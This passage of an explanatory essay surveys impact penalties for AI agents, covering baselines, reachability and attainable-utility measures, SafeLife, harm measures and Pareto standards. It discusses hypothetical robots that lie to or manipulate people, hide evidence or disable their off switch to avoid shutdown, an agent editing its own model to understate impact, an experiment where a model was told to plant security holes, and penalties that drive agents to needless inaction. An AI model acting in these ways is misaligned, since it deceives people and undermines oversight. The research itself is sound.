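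These results are arguments about idealized cases and don't show that every agent could build such a helper. A penalty on the agent's own power makes building one harder, because most ways of doing so increase what the agent can do. But a single way that doesn't is enough for the argument to hold, and there are worked examples in grid worlds.

### Effects that pass through people

A person can act as the helper, so the robot doesn't have to build one. Suppose an old cupboard is in the household robot's way, and removing it would save the robot time worth 8. If the robot takes the cupboard to the dump, the penalty is 20, so it leaves the cupboard where it is. But it could tell the owner that the cupboard has woodworm, and the owner would take it to the dump.

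If the penalty leaves out whatever people decide to do, the robot gains 8 by lying. A designer might leave it out because people are responsible for their own decisions. But leaving it out assumes that the robot can't influence people improperly, and also gives it a reason to do so.

If the penalty includes people's reactions, the lie carries a penalty of 20 and the robot doesn't tell it. But if the woodworm is real, telling the owner the truth also leads to the dump and carries the same penalty, so the robot has a reason to keep quiet. With the initial inaction baseline, it may also have a reason to interfere, as it did with the Saturday guests. If the robot uncovered the holes by moving a rug while cleaning, the loss of the cupboard would count against it. It could avoid this by sliding the rug back before the owner looks, or by blocking the call to the dump.

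A good penalty would plausibly deter crude control of people, because such control is itself a large effect. Locking the owner in the bedroom, for example, changes much more than losing a cupboard does. But sliding a rug back changes almost nothing, and it prevents a penalty of 20.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot is penalized once for the owner's reaction, as it was for the guests, and gains nothing by hiding the holes afterwards. It still has a reason not to report real woodworm. It may also have a reason to manipulate people if the model that calculates the penalty is worse at predicting them than the model the robot plans with. The robot could then achieve its goal through reactions that the penalty model doesn't predict.

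The initial inaction baseline counts both a helper's actions and the owner's decision against the robot, because neither the helper nor the owner would have acted that way without the robot. A designer who wants to hold the robot responsible for the helper but not for the owner has to specify which parts of the world make their own choices. Even a correct list of those would not settle the cupboard case, because the owner might throw the cupboard out after hearing either the truth or a lie. Distinguishing the two takes a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

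## Measuring change by lost options

The penalties in the last few examples all use made-up numbers, such as 20 for a lost cupboard. A designer who doesn't want to assign a value to everything in the house needs a deviation measure that works without such values.

One way to measure change is to describe the world in enormous detail and compare the descriptions. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed using millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. But a long list of variables doesn't determine how much each change matters. Naiff and Goel relay Armstrong's example of an AI whose actions tip the Earth very slightly off balance, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion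 years. If impact means displaced mass, that shift counts as a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth.

Researchers went on to test measures that count options instead. After the agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is whole. The penalty depends on how many states or goals the agent has put out of reach, so nobody has to specify that vases are valuable.

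Turner and colleagues give a reason to expect that this protects what people care about. They picture a designer who writes a reward, watches the agent act on it, and corrects the reward after noticing a mistake. The correction comes too late if the agent has already smashed the equipment. Spilled paint on a factory floor interferes with almost any use of the factory, so an agent that keeps many uses possible will probably keep the right one possible too, even if nobody has specified it.

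### One vase or a hundred

All three measures in common use start from how well the agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x → y) = the highest average of γᴺ that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps the journey takes. With γ at 0.99, a state 20 steps away has a reachability of 0.82, and a state the agent can never get to has 0. If γ is 1, distance drops out and R is the chance of ever arriving. The measures are then

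unreachability = 1 − R(actual → baseline)

relative reachability = the average, over all states x, of max(R(baseline → x) − R(actual → x), 0)

attainable utility = the average, over a set of goals g, of |V_g(baseline) − V_g(actual)|

Here V_g(s) is the highest score the agent could get on goal g starting from state s. Relative reachability is close to a special case of attainable utility, with one goal for each state, that of being in it.

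Suppose a shelf holds 100 vases, which the robot can break but not mend. Each state specifies which vases are broken, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, and the robot can reach all of them if every vase starts whole. Suppose also that γ is 1 and that the robot's score on a goal is the score of the best state it can still end up in. The table compares the result of one action with a baseline in which all the vases are whole.

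| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, random goals | Attainable utility, one goal per vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | almost 0 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 1 | almost 1 | 0.001 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | almost 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Unreachability is at its maximum as soon as the robot breaks one vase, because the full shelf can then never be restored. Breaking more vases doesn't increase the measure, so it gives the robot no reason to squeeze past the shelf and break one vase instead of walking straight through.

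Relative reachability does separate the two cases, but not by much. Each broken vase halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the first one adds 0.5 to the penalty and the other 99 together add another 0.5.

Attainable utility depends on the goals chosen. A random goal, like those in Turner and colleagues' experiments, gives every state a random score between 0 and 1. The best of m such scores averages m/(m + 1). With 90 vases broken, the robot still has 1,024 states to choose from, and the best of them scores about 0.999 on average, so it has lost almost no attainable utility. The penalty grows in proportion to the damage only if each vase has its own goal, "keep this one whole", which requires somebody to have thought of the vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for relative reachability, weighting the states by how much people value them and learning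 the weights from human feedback.

### The box in the way

Krakovna and colleagues compared unreachability with alternative measures in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. On the shortest path, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box stays forever. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and could later push it back.

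Neither path allows an exact return to the start, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Unreachability is therefore 1 on both paths, and the agent takes the shorter one. In the experiments, the agent with this measure left the box in the corner and scored 0 with every baseline. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility scored near 1 with every baseline, because a box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is elsewhere, while a box on the right rules out only a few. Krakovna granted on AXRP that the impossible return is partly an accident of this toy world, but thought it reflected something real, since changes can be more or less reversible.

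*Learning to Undo* (2025) still penalizes actions that can't be undone. Its agent learns an estimate Φ of how reversible each action is and loses λ(1 − Φ) for taking it. If Φ is 0 for every irreversible action, an action that breaks one vase again gets the same penalty as one that breaks a hundred.

### Losses only, or every change

Relative reachability counts only losses, state by state, so the agent can't make up for a broken vase by opening up some other possibility. A penalty on changes in the agent's total control over its future would allow this, because the agent could destroy one thing and put another in its place without changing the total.

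The formula for attainable utility counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose it so that an agent would be penalized for avoiding shutdown. Suppose the robot has ten other goals, each worth 1 to it while it is running and 0 once it is off. If it does nothing, its owner will switch it off at noon. If it disables the switch, it keeps the full value of all ten. Compared with doing nothing, it has lost no ability, so a penalty on losses alone is 0, while a penalty on all changes is 1, the largest possible here.

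Krakovna and colleagues tested this case in the off-switch world described earlier. With the initial inaction baseline, the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalized only losses disabled the switch, while the versions that penalized all changes left it alone. Every version left it alone with the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. Turner and colleagues found the same split using a stepwise baseline and rollouts. Their loss-only agent failed the off-switch test and passed the other four, while the agent penalized for all changes passed all five.

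The result depends on shutdown ending the episode, as it does in both simulated experiments. Krakovna and colleagues note that the result doesn't hold in another standard test, where the interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode goes on.

Counting gained options in the penalty also discourages much of what people want machines to do. If repairing the heating lets the robot pursue two of its ten goals that it couldn't pursue before, the repair gets a penalty of 0.2 when gains count and zero when only losses do. Krakovna and colleagues list this as the disadvantage of penalizing all changes, which hinders an agent more than a loss-only penalty does in bringing about desirable change.

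A loss-only penalty works less well as the agent gets more capable. Naiff and Goel point out that a powerful enough agent can take drastic actions without losing options, because it has so many ways to reach any state. A robot that owned a vase factory could smash every vase in the house and still reach any state with whole vases in it. The all-change version penalizes the robot for acquiring the factory, provided it does so for itself and not for a helper.

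### SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. Krakovna and colleagues call this intractable for anything more complex than a gridworld, as the shelf of vases illustrates. Attainable utility needs only one value function per goal. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough in their version of the box world. They took this as evidence that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise they should have needed an enormous number of random goals to find one resembling "don't have side effects".

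An environment with dozens of states is a weak test, though. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder one, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have. The paper said the option-based measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the attainable utility measure in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

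The SafeLife agent walks around a large grid and creates or destroys cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which don't affect the reward and which the agent can disturb just by coming close. The side-effect score is the distance between the green cells at the end of an episode and where they would have been if the grid had run without the agent. Disturbing one pattern adds roughly 4 to the score. The researchers therefore judged a stepwise method by an initial inaction baseline.

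Learning random scores for billions of states would have taken far too long, so the researchers used a single, automatically generated goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this goal, then 3.9 million steps on the real task, with a penalty for every action that changed that ability compared with doing nothing. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

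| Task | Reward, against no penalty | Side effects, against no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting value. On the second and third tasks, where nothing moves by itself, this led to fewer side effects than attainable utility, but the agent earned less reward. On the last task, the agent with this cruder penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

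In 2020 this was the first method to reduce side effects in a complex world without being given a description of them, while still doing the task. But the numbers vary a good deal. In a separate sweep of settings on the first task, the default setting kept 98% of the reward but had just over half the side effects, against 28% in the main comparison. The agents were tested on the same eight levels they trained on, and side effects tended to rise when there were more levels, though they always stayed below those of the agent without a penalty. Penalties based on four or eight goals did badly, the opposite of the result in the small worlds, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why. They also suspected that the penalty was helping the agent learn its task, which would be useful but isn't the purpose of an impact penalty.

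### What researchers have built on it since

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* uses a loss-only penalty with random goals in small worlds modelled on a Chinese story, in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a target quickly. When an empty vat stood on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left whole from 3.8% to 99.5%. When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent without a penalty freed them in 98.7% of episodes, because the vat was in its way. The penalty cut that to 0.3%, since it measures only the agent's own options, not the person's. Adding a second term, in which the agent imagines itself in the trapped person's position, raised the rate to 99.8%.

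Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives attainable utility a smaller part in a larger design. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi argues that no single reward can guarantee this in general, and uses five objectives in strict order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having low impact, and only then doing the task. The low-impact objective is a version of attainable utility for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world:

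penalty = the average, over the chosen utilities u, of |E[u] before the action − E[u] after it|

where E[u] is the average of u over the states the agent thinks it may be in.

The weights ensure that no gain on the task can outweigh a penalty large enough to count. If the task's value lies between −B and B, and c is the smallest penalty that should count, the weight on low impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task. With B at 10 and c at 0.1, it must be more than 200 times as large. Nayebi proves that, in a single round with a person who may press the off switch, the best policy for such an agent is to wait for the person, leave the switch working, be truthful and keep the penalty at its minimum. Another theorem covers longer runs and agents that create other agents, and gives an upper limit on how often imperfectly learned versions fail.

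Protection of the off switch no longer depends on whether the penalty counts gains, because the off switch has its own objective. But no task is important enough to justify more impact than the least the agent can manage. Nayebi also defines "doing nothing" as leaving the world exactly as it is. That is harmless in one round, but in a world that changes on its own it would bring back the starting-state problem, and the agent would be penalized for the diner's meal.

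Researchers who test today's agents tend to ask instead whether the agent stayed within what the user had authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. An agent that moves a meeting without being asked has closed almost no options, since anyone can move the meeting back, but it has still exceeded its authorization.

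### How strong the penalty should be

Whatever the measure, the designer still has to choose the scale β. An action is better for the agent than doing nothing if its task reward is more than β times its deviation. Each action therefore has a threshold for β, which is its reward divided by its deviation. In the earlier example, the threshold was 0.2 for the shortcut through the vase, which had a reward of 1, and 4 for the omelette.

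That range is wide only because the shortcut was worth so little. If the shortcut were worth 19, its threshold would be 3.8. Krakovna and colleagues tried the values 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 in their experiments. With that list, the agent would break the vase at 3 and refuse to make the omelette at 10, so the designer would miss the values that work. If the shortcut were worth 25, no value would work.

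Armstrong and Levinstein considered starting with a β so large that the AI does nothing and lowering it until the AI does something useful. They didn't think this was safe, because after a million small steps in which the AI does nothing, the next step could skip the safe range and enter the dangerous one. Naiff and Goel add that the designer might not notice the danger, because the agent may foresee long-term effects of its actions that people don't.

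Turner and colleagues made the number easier to compare between worlds by dividing the penalty by everything the agent could attain by doing nothing. In their small worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so all the agent's other goals drop to zero and the divided penalty is exactly 1. Finishing the task is then worth 1 − β, and an agent with β above 1 never finishes. They used 0.67. (The penalty for finishing is a by-product of how the episodes end and has nothing to do with damage.)

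The timing of the penalty during training also matters. In SafeLife, the researchers raised β gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that the agent learned its task before the penalty had much effect. An agent that meets a strong penalty early has no time to adapt and settles for doing nothing. A final β of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and above that it stopped moving altogether. *RLVP* (2026) calls this problem in training present-day agents the "pure-penalty inaction trap". It recommends keeping the reward for the outcome as the main signal, attaching penalties only to specific bad actions that a program can check, such as a destructive command, and pairing each penalty with credit for complying.

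Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the strength change while the agent is at work. They replace the goals with scores from any set of overseers, for instance smaller language models, and penalize an action by how far its scores are from those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the strength is adjusted by a simple rule:

new β = old β + η × (harm − target)

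Harm is scored from 0 to 1 for the step just taken, the target is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The agent becomes more cautious when harm is above the target and bolder when it is below.

Above some value of β, the agent provably takes the baseline action every time. Other designers try to avoid this outcome, but here the guarantee depends on it. If the baseline action is harmless, the rule can always raise β enough to stop the harm, so in the long run the average can't exceed the target.

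In the main test, an AI agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, it had secret instructions to plant a security hole in the most thorough patch. The baseline was the patch with the least work in it. A weaker model scored the patches, using ten calls for each one.

| Rule for choosing the patch | Problems solved | Patches with a planted hole |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 12.0% | 0% |
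| Target of 5% | 14.3% | 5.0% |
| Target of 25% | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Always the most thorough | 29.0% | 55.0% |

The method meets its targets, but when they are strict it gains only 2.3 percentage points over the safest choice. Overman and Bayati say it suits a steady rate of ordinary harm better than very rare catastrophes. It also needs someone to determine whether each step did harm, and a baseline that does no harm, which a driver on a winding road doesn't have.

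### When everything the agent does changes everything

In some environments no value of β works, because small differences grow. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which disturbs the air, then the weather, and eventually the timing of a child's conception, so a different person is born.

Lindner and colleagues describe what this does to an agent with an impact penalty. Almost any action leaves the world very different from how inaction would have left it, so every action carries a large penalty and the agent does best by standing still. If the designer lowers β until the agent moves, the penalty is too weak to stop real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish damage from ordinary drift. An agent that forecasts better does worse, because it can trace more of the consequences of each step. How much this matters depends on which actions set off the chaos. If walking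 does, the penalty makes the agent useless, but if only firing a weapon does, the penalty can rule that out and leave the agent useful.

Coarser descriptions of the world help only a little. An agent that ignores the position of each leaf still has to record storms, and its footsteps may have affected whether one occurred.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest comparing probabilities instead of single histories. Suppose the robot opens a door in March, and the stirred air keeps 10 June dry when it would otherwise have rained. The robot has changed the weather if we compare the two histories. But nobody could have predicted in March how opening the door would affect the rain. The chance of rain on 10 June was 30% whether the door was open or shut, so the difference in probability is 0. If the robot had seeded the clouds and raised the chance to 90%, the difference would be 0.6. They apply the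 same reasoning to an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice, who wins. The effect is large, but they don't want to count it as high impact, because many other small things could have swung such an election.

This measure compares two forecasts. The earlier averaging, which gave an agent a reason to block the door against a clumsy visitor, compared what actually happened with an average. If the vase has a 90% chance of surviving the visit whether or not the agent is in the room, an agent that stays out of the way has no penalty, and one that blocks the door raises the chance to 100% and incurs a penalty of 0.1.

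The formula needs care. Armstrong and Levinstein offer, as one possibility,

R = the largest difference, over all descriptions v of the world, between P(v | AI on) and P(v | AI off)

With billions of variables, every complete description of the world is extremely unlikely. Suppose the world without the AI could turn out in a million equally likely ways, and the world with it in a million entirely different ones. The largest difference in probability is then one in a million, even though the AI has changed every possible outcome. The formula detects an AI that steers the world to one particular outcome, but not one that wrecks it unpredictably. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would detect both.

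The probabilities in these proposals are the agent's own estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's ignorance makes the approach easier, because a forecaster that can't foresee an effect assigns it much the same probability either way. This removes the penalty for the breakfast, but it would also remove the penalty for a disaster that the agent was too ignorant to foresee. An AI that could work out how the apricots would affect the vote would face a higher penalty again. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent that scores itself gains from altering its own model of the world until the model shows little impact.

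In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that implemented the suggestion. Nayebi's penalty implements part of it by averaging over the agent's beliefs, but it compares the world after the action with the world before it, not with what the world would have become without the agent.

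## Which changes are improvements, and for whom

Comparing probabilities separates an agent's effects from the weather's, but it doesn't show whether the agent's changes are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant. The AI gets a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases relative to an idle plant. It can make the product by several reactions, each of which produces different waste.

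Suppose one reaction releases 2 kilograms of chlorine an hour, another releases 50 kilograms of oxygen an hour, and each makes a product worth 10 an hour. Each kilogram of chlorine does damage worth 30 to the people living nearby, and the oxygen does none.

| Choice | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.3 | Score at β = 6 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine reaction | 9.8 | 9.4 | −2 | −50 |
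| Oxygen reaction | 5 | −5 | −290 | 10 |
| Plant idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI chooses the chlorine reaction when β is between 0 and 5 and shuts the plant down when β is above 5. It doesn't choose the oxygen at any penalty strength.

A penalty on mass also discourages good surprises. If the AI discovered a free way to take 40 kilograms of carbon dioxide out of the air, then at a β of 0.1 it would lose 4 points for using it. Lindner and colleagues think that very good unexpected outcomes may be rare, but that an analysis of impact penalties shouldn't ignore them.

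The designer could instead weight each substance by how much it matters. With a penalty of 30 per kilogram of chlorine, no penalty for oxygen and a bonus for captured carbon dioxide, the AI picks the oxygen reaction and captures the carbon dioxide. But this requires the designer to write a list again. If a third reaction earns 11 but releases mercury, and mercury isn't on the list, the AI switches to that reaction. The designer could treat every unlisted substance as if it were chlorine, which would keep out the mercury but also any harmless gas that nobody had listed.

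Lindner and colleagues say that how to specify such values is an open problem. They suggest, among other things, using a large penalty as a signal that the AI should ask its designer. The plant's AI would then have to ask about oxygen only once.

### Pedestrians, pigeons and cats

Researchers have disagreed about how much information a measure needs about what matters. Krakovna, writing as Vika on the forum LessWrong, used the example of the car at the red light in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020). Stuart Armstrong replied that the example showed a need for "semantic structure", meaning built-in knowledge of what things are and what they mean to people. A pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, but a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine.

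Krakovna disagreed, arguing that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon, and that the deviation measure should determine how much each effect counts. A measure based on lost options would penalize hitting the pedestrian more than scaring the pigeon, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options.

Koen Holtman, who has also worked on measures of this kind, gave the example of a car that has to drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how these lives compare, and Holtman doubted that anyone could reproduce them by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options. The formula also counts the agent's own options. A delivery van that kills a cat can still make all its deliveries, while one that swerves and bursts a tyre on the kerb loses a day's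 worth, so the formula favours hitting the cat.

Alex Turner mainly wanted impact measures to stop very capable AI systems from seizing power, and thought that a clean solution to this problem, if one existed, wouldn't need semantic structure. For ordinary side effects, Turner thought a measure could get a long way without that structure, but not all the way. Cats matter more than pigeons only because of what people value, and a vase on the other side of the planet will never affect what the agent can do.

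Krakovna then made a similar concession. She wanted to use as little semantic structure as possible but thought a measure was unlikely to work without any. She suggested that an agent might learn what it needed by observing how people have arranged the world, and then give more weight to states in which the cats are alive. Holtman answered that such knowledge still comes from people. If an owner can press a button marked "do not like", the agent receives a single bit, but that bit depends on everything the owner knows and cares about. By the end of the thread, nobody was defending a measure with no knowledge of human values, but they still disagreed about how much it needs and how it should get it.

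### Net gain and harm

Even a designer with the right value for every outcome can miss something by looking only at the total. In the earlier example, two drugs each raise survival from 50% to 80%, but the gentle one never kills a patient and the risky one kills 20%. Richens and colleagues tell them apart by calculating harm and benefit separately:

harm = average of max(0, value under the default action − actual value)

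benefit = average of max(0, actual value − value under the default action)

The average runs over what might have happened to the same patient under the default action, given what did happen. Because of the "max", a patient who did better than she would have done by default adds nothing to the harm, and so can't cancel out somebody else's death. Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities add up to the familiar comparison:

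expected value of the action − expected value of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

For every 100 patients, the gentle drug saves 30 who would have died and kills nobody. The risky drug saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived, so each drug saves 30 more patients than it kills. To make an agent prefer the gentle drug, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from each drug's value, where λ sets how heavily harm counts. Any λ above 0 is enough, though the agent will still accept harm for a large enough gain. If a better version of the risky drug cured 85% and killed 15%, it would save 42.5 patients who would have died and kill 7.5 who would have lived. The agent would choose it over the gentle drug if λ were below about 0.67.

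Nobody can observe the harm directly, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. A trial of either drug would show 80% of treated patients surviving and 50% of untreated ones. Those results fit both a drug that kills nobody and one that kills 20 of every 100 patients, all of whom would have recovered on their own. To find the true number, the designer needs a causal model of how each patient's outcome depends on the treatment and on everything else about her. When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues can calculate an upper limit for the harm. They also prove that any measure based only on what happened will fail to identify harmful actions in some situations.

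The method was tested on choosing the dose of a drug, using a model fitted to data from a randomised trial. Choosing the dose with the best average effect led to unnecessarily harmful doses. The method found significantly less harmful doses that worked as well. These harms are estimates from the model, since the same patient could not be given two doses at once.

Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100 without the assistant, she loses $2,000.

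The usual way to make such an assistant cautious is to subtract a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely the return can vary.

| Penalty per unit of variance | Multiply by the best factor | Clever trade | Cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 125 | 90 | 80 |
| 0.003 | 83 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.004 | 62.5 | 70 | 80 |

The assistant never makes the clever trade, although the trade can only help Alice. With a small penalty it gambles, and with a larger one it cancels the investment, because it treats rises and falls in the value of Alice's investment as if the assistant had caused them.

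An assistant that penalizes harm, with Alice's untouched investment as the default, avoids this problem. The trade causes no harm, so the assistant makes it once λ, the weight on harm, is large enough to rule out the gamble. With these numbers, that takes a λ of about 12. Multiplying by 20 raises the average return by $1,900, while the expected harm is only about $158, because Alice loses money in fewer than one case in six. A designer who doubled the weight on harm, expecting that to make the assistant careful, would still get the gamble.

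### The default, the cat and the cold house

The harm depends on which default the designer chooses. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo as the default for judging a medicine, and standard clinical practice for judging a doctor accused of negligence. Here are the numbers for the two drugs, assuming that whether the risky drug kills a patient is independent of how she would respond to the gentle one.

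| Action | Default | Saved, per 100 patients | Killed, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle drug | No treatment | 30 | 0 |
| Risky drug | No treatment | 40 | 10 |
| Risky drug | Gentle drug | 16 | 16 |
| No treatment | Gentle drug | 0 | 30 |

A doctor who withholds treatment does no harm if the default is no treatment, but causes 30 deaths in every 100 patients if the gentle drug is already standard.

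A second difficulty is that something else might have done the same damage. Suppose the household robot steps on Ada's glasses, and that if it hadn't, the cat would have knocked them off the table and broken them a minute later. The glasses are broken by evening either way, so the formula gives zero harm, although the robot plainly broke them. Philosophers call this preemption, because the robot's action prevents the cat's. Such cases have led some philosophers to reject the counterfactual account. Richens and colleagues argue that researchers already study the same cases when they ask what caused an event. For such cases they propose a more complicated version of their measure, which takes into account the path by which an action leads to its result.

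Whether the zero is a mistake depends on its use. If the robot has to step on either the glasses or Ada's foot, it should step on the glasses, since they are about to break anyway. But if Ada wants to know who should pay for new ones, the fact that the cat would have broken them doesn't excuse the robot. The zero can also mislead a designer who runs several robots. If two robots are each about to break the glasses, neither does any harm by this measure, because the other would have broken them anyway. For the same reason, neither of the two AIs aiming the laser had any impact.

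The third difficulty is failing to help. If inaction is the default, an agent that does nothing causes zero harm, whatever it allows to happen. Richens and colleagues note that Asimov's fictional law against allowing humanity to come to harm through inaction leaves it unclear whether a robot that stands by causes harm or only fails to benefit anyone. Suppose a harm-averse robot can try to repair Ada's heating. The repair succeeds 95% of the time, which is worth 20, and otherwise breaks something worth 10, so the expected benefit is 19 and the expected harm is 0.5. If λ is above 37, the robot leaves Ada in the cold and is counted as causing no harm.

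*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, offers a rival definition. It starts from a default outcome instead of a default action, as in the examples of the waiter's tip and the car that hits a fence. Roughly, an action harms someone if three things are true:

1. She ends up worse off than in the default outcome.
2. The action, rather than some specified alternative, caused the worse outcome.
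3. The alternative would not have left her even worse off.

For the second condition, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a test of causation that can hold some actual facts fixed. If we hold fixed the fact that the cat never touched the glasses and imagine that the robot hadn't stepped on them, the glasses are whole, so the robot caused the damage. The third condition doesn't excuse the robot either, because the cat would have left the glasses just as broken.

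Under this definition, failing to help someone harms them only if help was the default, just as the missing tip harmed the waiter only if tipping was the default. If a house with a robot is warm by default, a robot that leaves the heating broken harms Ada. The designer therefore has to decide what each person is entitled to expect, which the facts about the heating don't settle. The formula from Richens and colleagues instead requires a decision about what the agent would normally do, and the facts don't settle that either.

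### More than one person

A single number for how good a change is doesn't show who it is good for. Suppose the robot vacuums at night. This is worth +6 to Ada, who likes a clean floor at breakfast, and −2 to her grandson Ben, who sleeps badly. The total is +4, so vacuuming is better than doing nothing overall, but worse for Ben.

Economists have a stricter test. A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Vacuuming at night fails because of Ben, but vacuuming at noon while he is out passes. We don't have to weigh Ada's gains against Ben's losses, because the test doesn't allow any losses.

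When outcomes depend on chance, the designer also has to say whether the test applies to people's prospects or to what happens to them. The risky drug is a Pareto improvement on no treatment in terms of prospects, because it raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 80%, but not in terms of outcomes, because 10 patients in every 100 die who would have lived without it.

The test on outcomes is hard to pass when an action affects many people. If an AI's action gives each of 8 billion people the same one-in-a-million chance of ending up worse off, about 8,000 of them will, on average. If these risks are independent, the chance that nobody ends up worse off is effectively zero.

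### The fanatic's veto

Some proposals for very powerful AI use Pareto improvements as a standard. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple, who writes as Davidad, argues that people planning to change the course of the world with AI have an ethical duty to propose plans that are "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". Dalrymple's method is the Nash bargaining solution, in which the AI considers everyone's preferences and looks for the option that gives the largest product of people's gains compared with a fallback. The fallback is a random dictator, where the AI picks one person at random and does what that person wants.

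Thomas Cederborg objected that this fallback gives power to people who want to hurt others, because the more harm they want to do, the worse the agreement that the others will accept. Suppose nine people out of ten would each choose a world worth 10 to everyone, and the tenth, a fanatic, would have the AI torture the others, which is worth −1,000 to each of them. The fallback is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 to each of the nine, so they gain from any agreement worth more than −91 to them. If the fanatic only wanted to do them harm worth −10, the fallback would be worth 8, and they could hold out for an agreement worth more than 8.

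One way to fix this is to let people bargain only over Pareto improvements, which rules out torture. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, posted on LessWrong in January 2025, Cederborg argues that this leaves nothing to bargain over, because in a large population any action by a powerful AI, including inaction, will leave someone worse off than if there were no AI. The argument needs only two people. One is a fanatic who believes that any powerful AI has a duty to punish a certain heretic, and who would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. The other is the heretic. If the AI punishes the heretic, the heretic is worse off than without the AI. If it doesn't, the fanatic is worse off by the fanatic's own standards.

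The logic is sound, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that nothing can make up for the fanatic's objection. Suppose the AI can hand out 20 gifts among ten people. Each gift is worth 1 to whoever gets it, but one spiteful person loses 1 for every gift that goes to someone else. If the AI gives the spiteful person 11 gifts and everyone else one, the others gain 1 each and the spiteful person gains 11 − 9 = 2. That is a Pareto improvement, though an unfair one. Cederborg's fanatic must therefore be someone whom no number of gifts would satisfy. Among billions of people there is very probably at least one, unless such views disappear once people know all the facts and have thought them through, which is hard to predict.

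The argument also assumes that the fanatic's views about the heretic count as part of the fanatic's welfare. If being worse off means having less health, money or freedom, an unpunished heretic doesn't make the fanatic worse off. Economists often make this assumption without saying so when they call a policy a Pareto improvement. For an AI, somebody has to decide explicitly, and the rule has to distinguish Ben's dislike of noise at night, which should count, from a dislike of the heretic's happiness. Dalrymple asks for improvements both by people's own standards and from an impersonal view of well-being, so a fanatic's preferences still count in half of the standard.

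The third assumption concerns inaction, which makes someone worse off only if the reference is a world in which the AI doesn't exist. If the reference is the AI doing nothing, inaction changes nothing and harms nobody. But every other action would still fail if another fanatic didn't mind an idle AI but objected to any AI that acts without punishing heretics, as one might.

Dalrymple asks for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, so the proposal isn't refuted if no plan is a perfect one. But to decide which of two imperfect plans is closer, the designer has to compare one person's loss with another's, and the main attraction of the Pareto test was that it avoided such comparisons.

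### Could the winners pay the losers?

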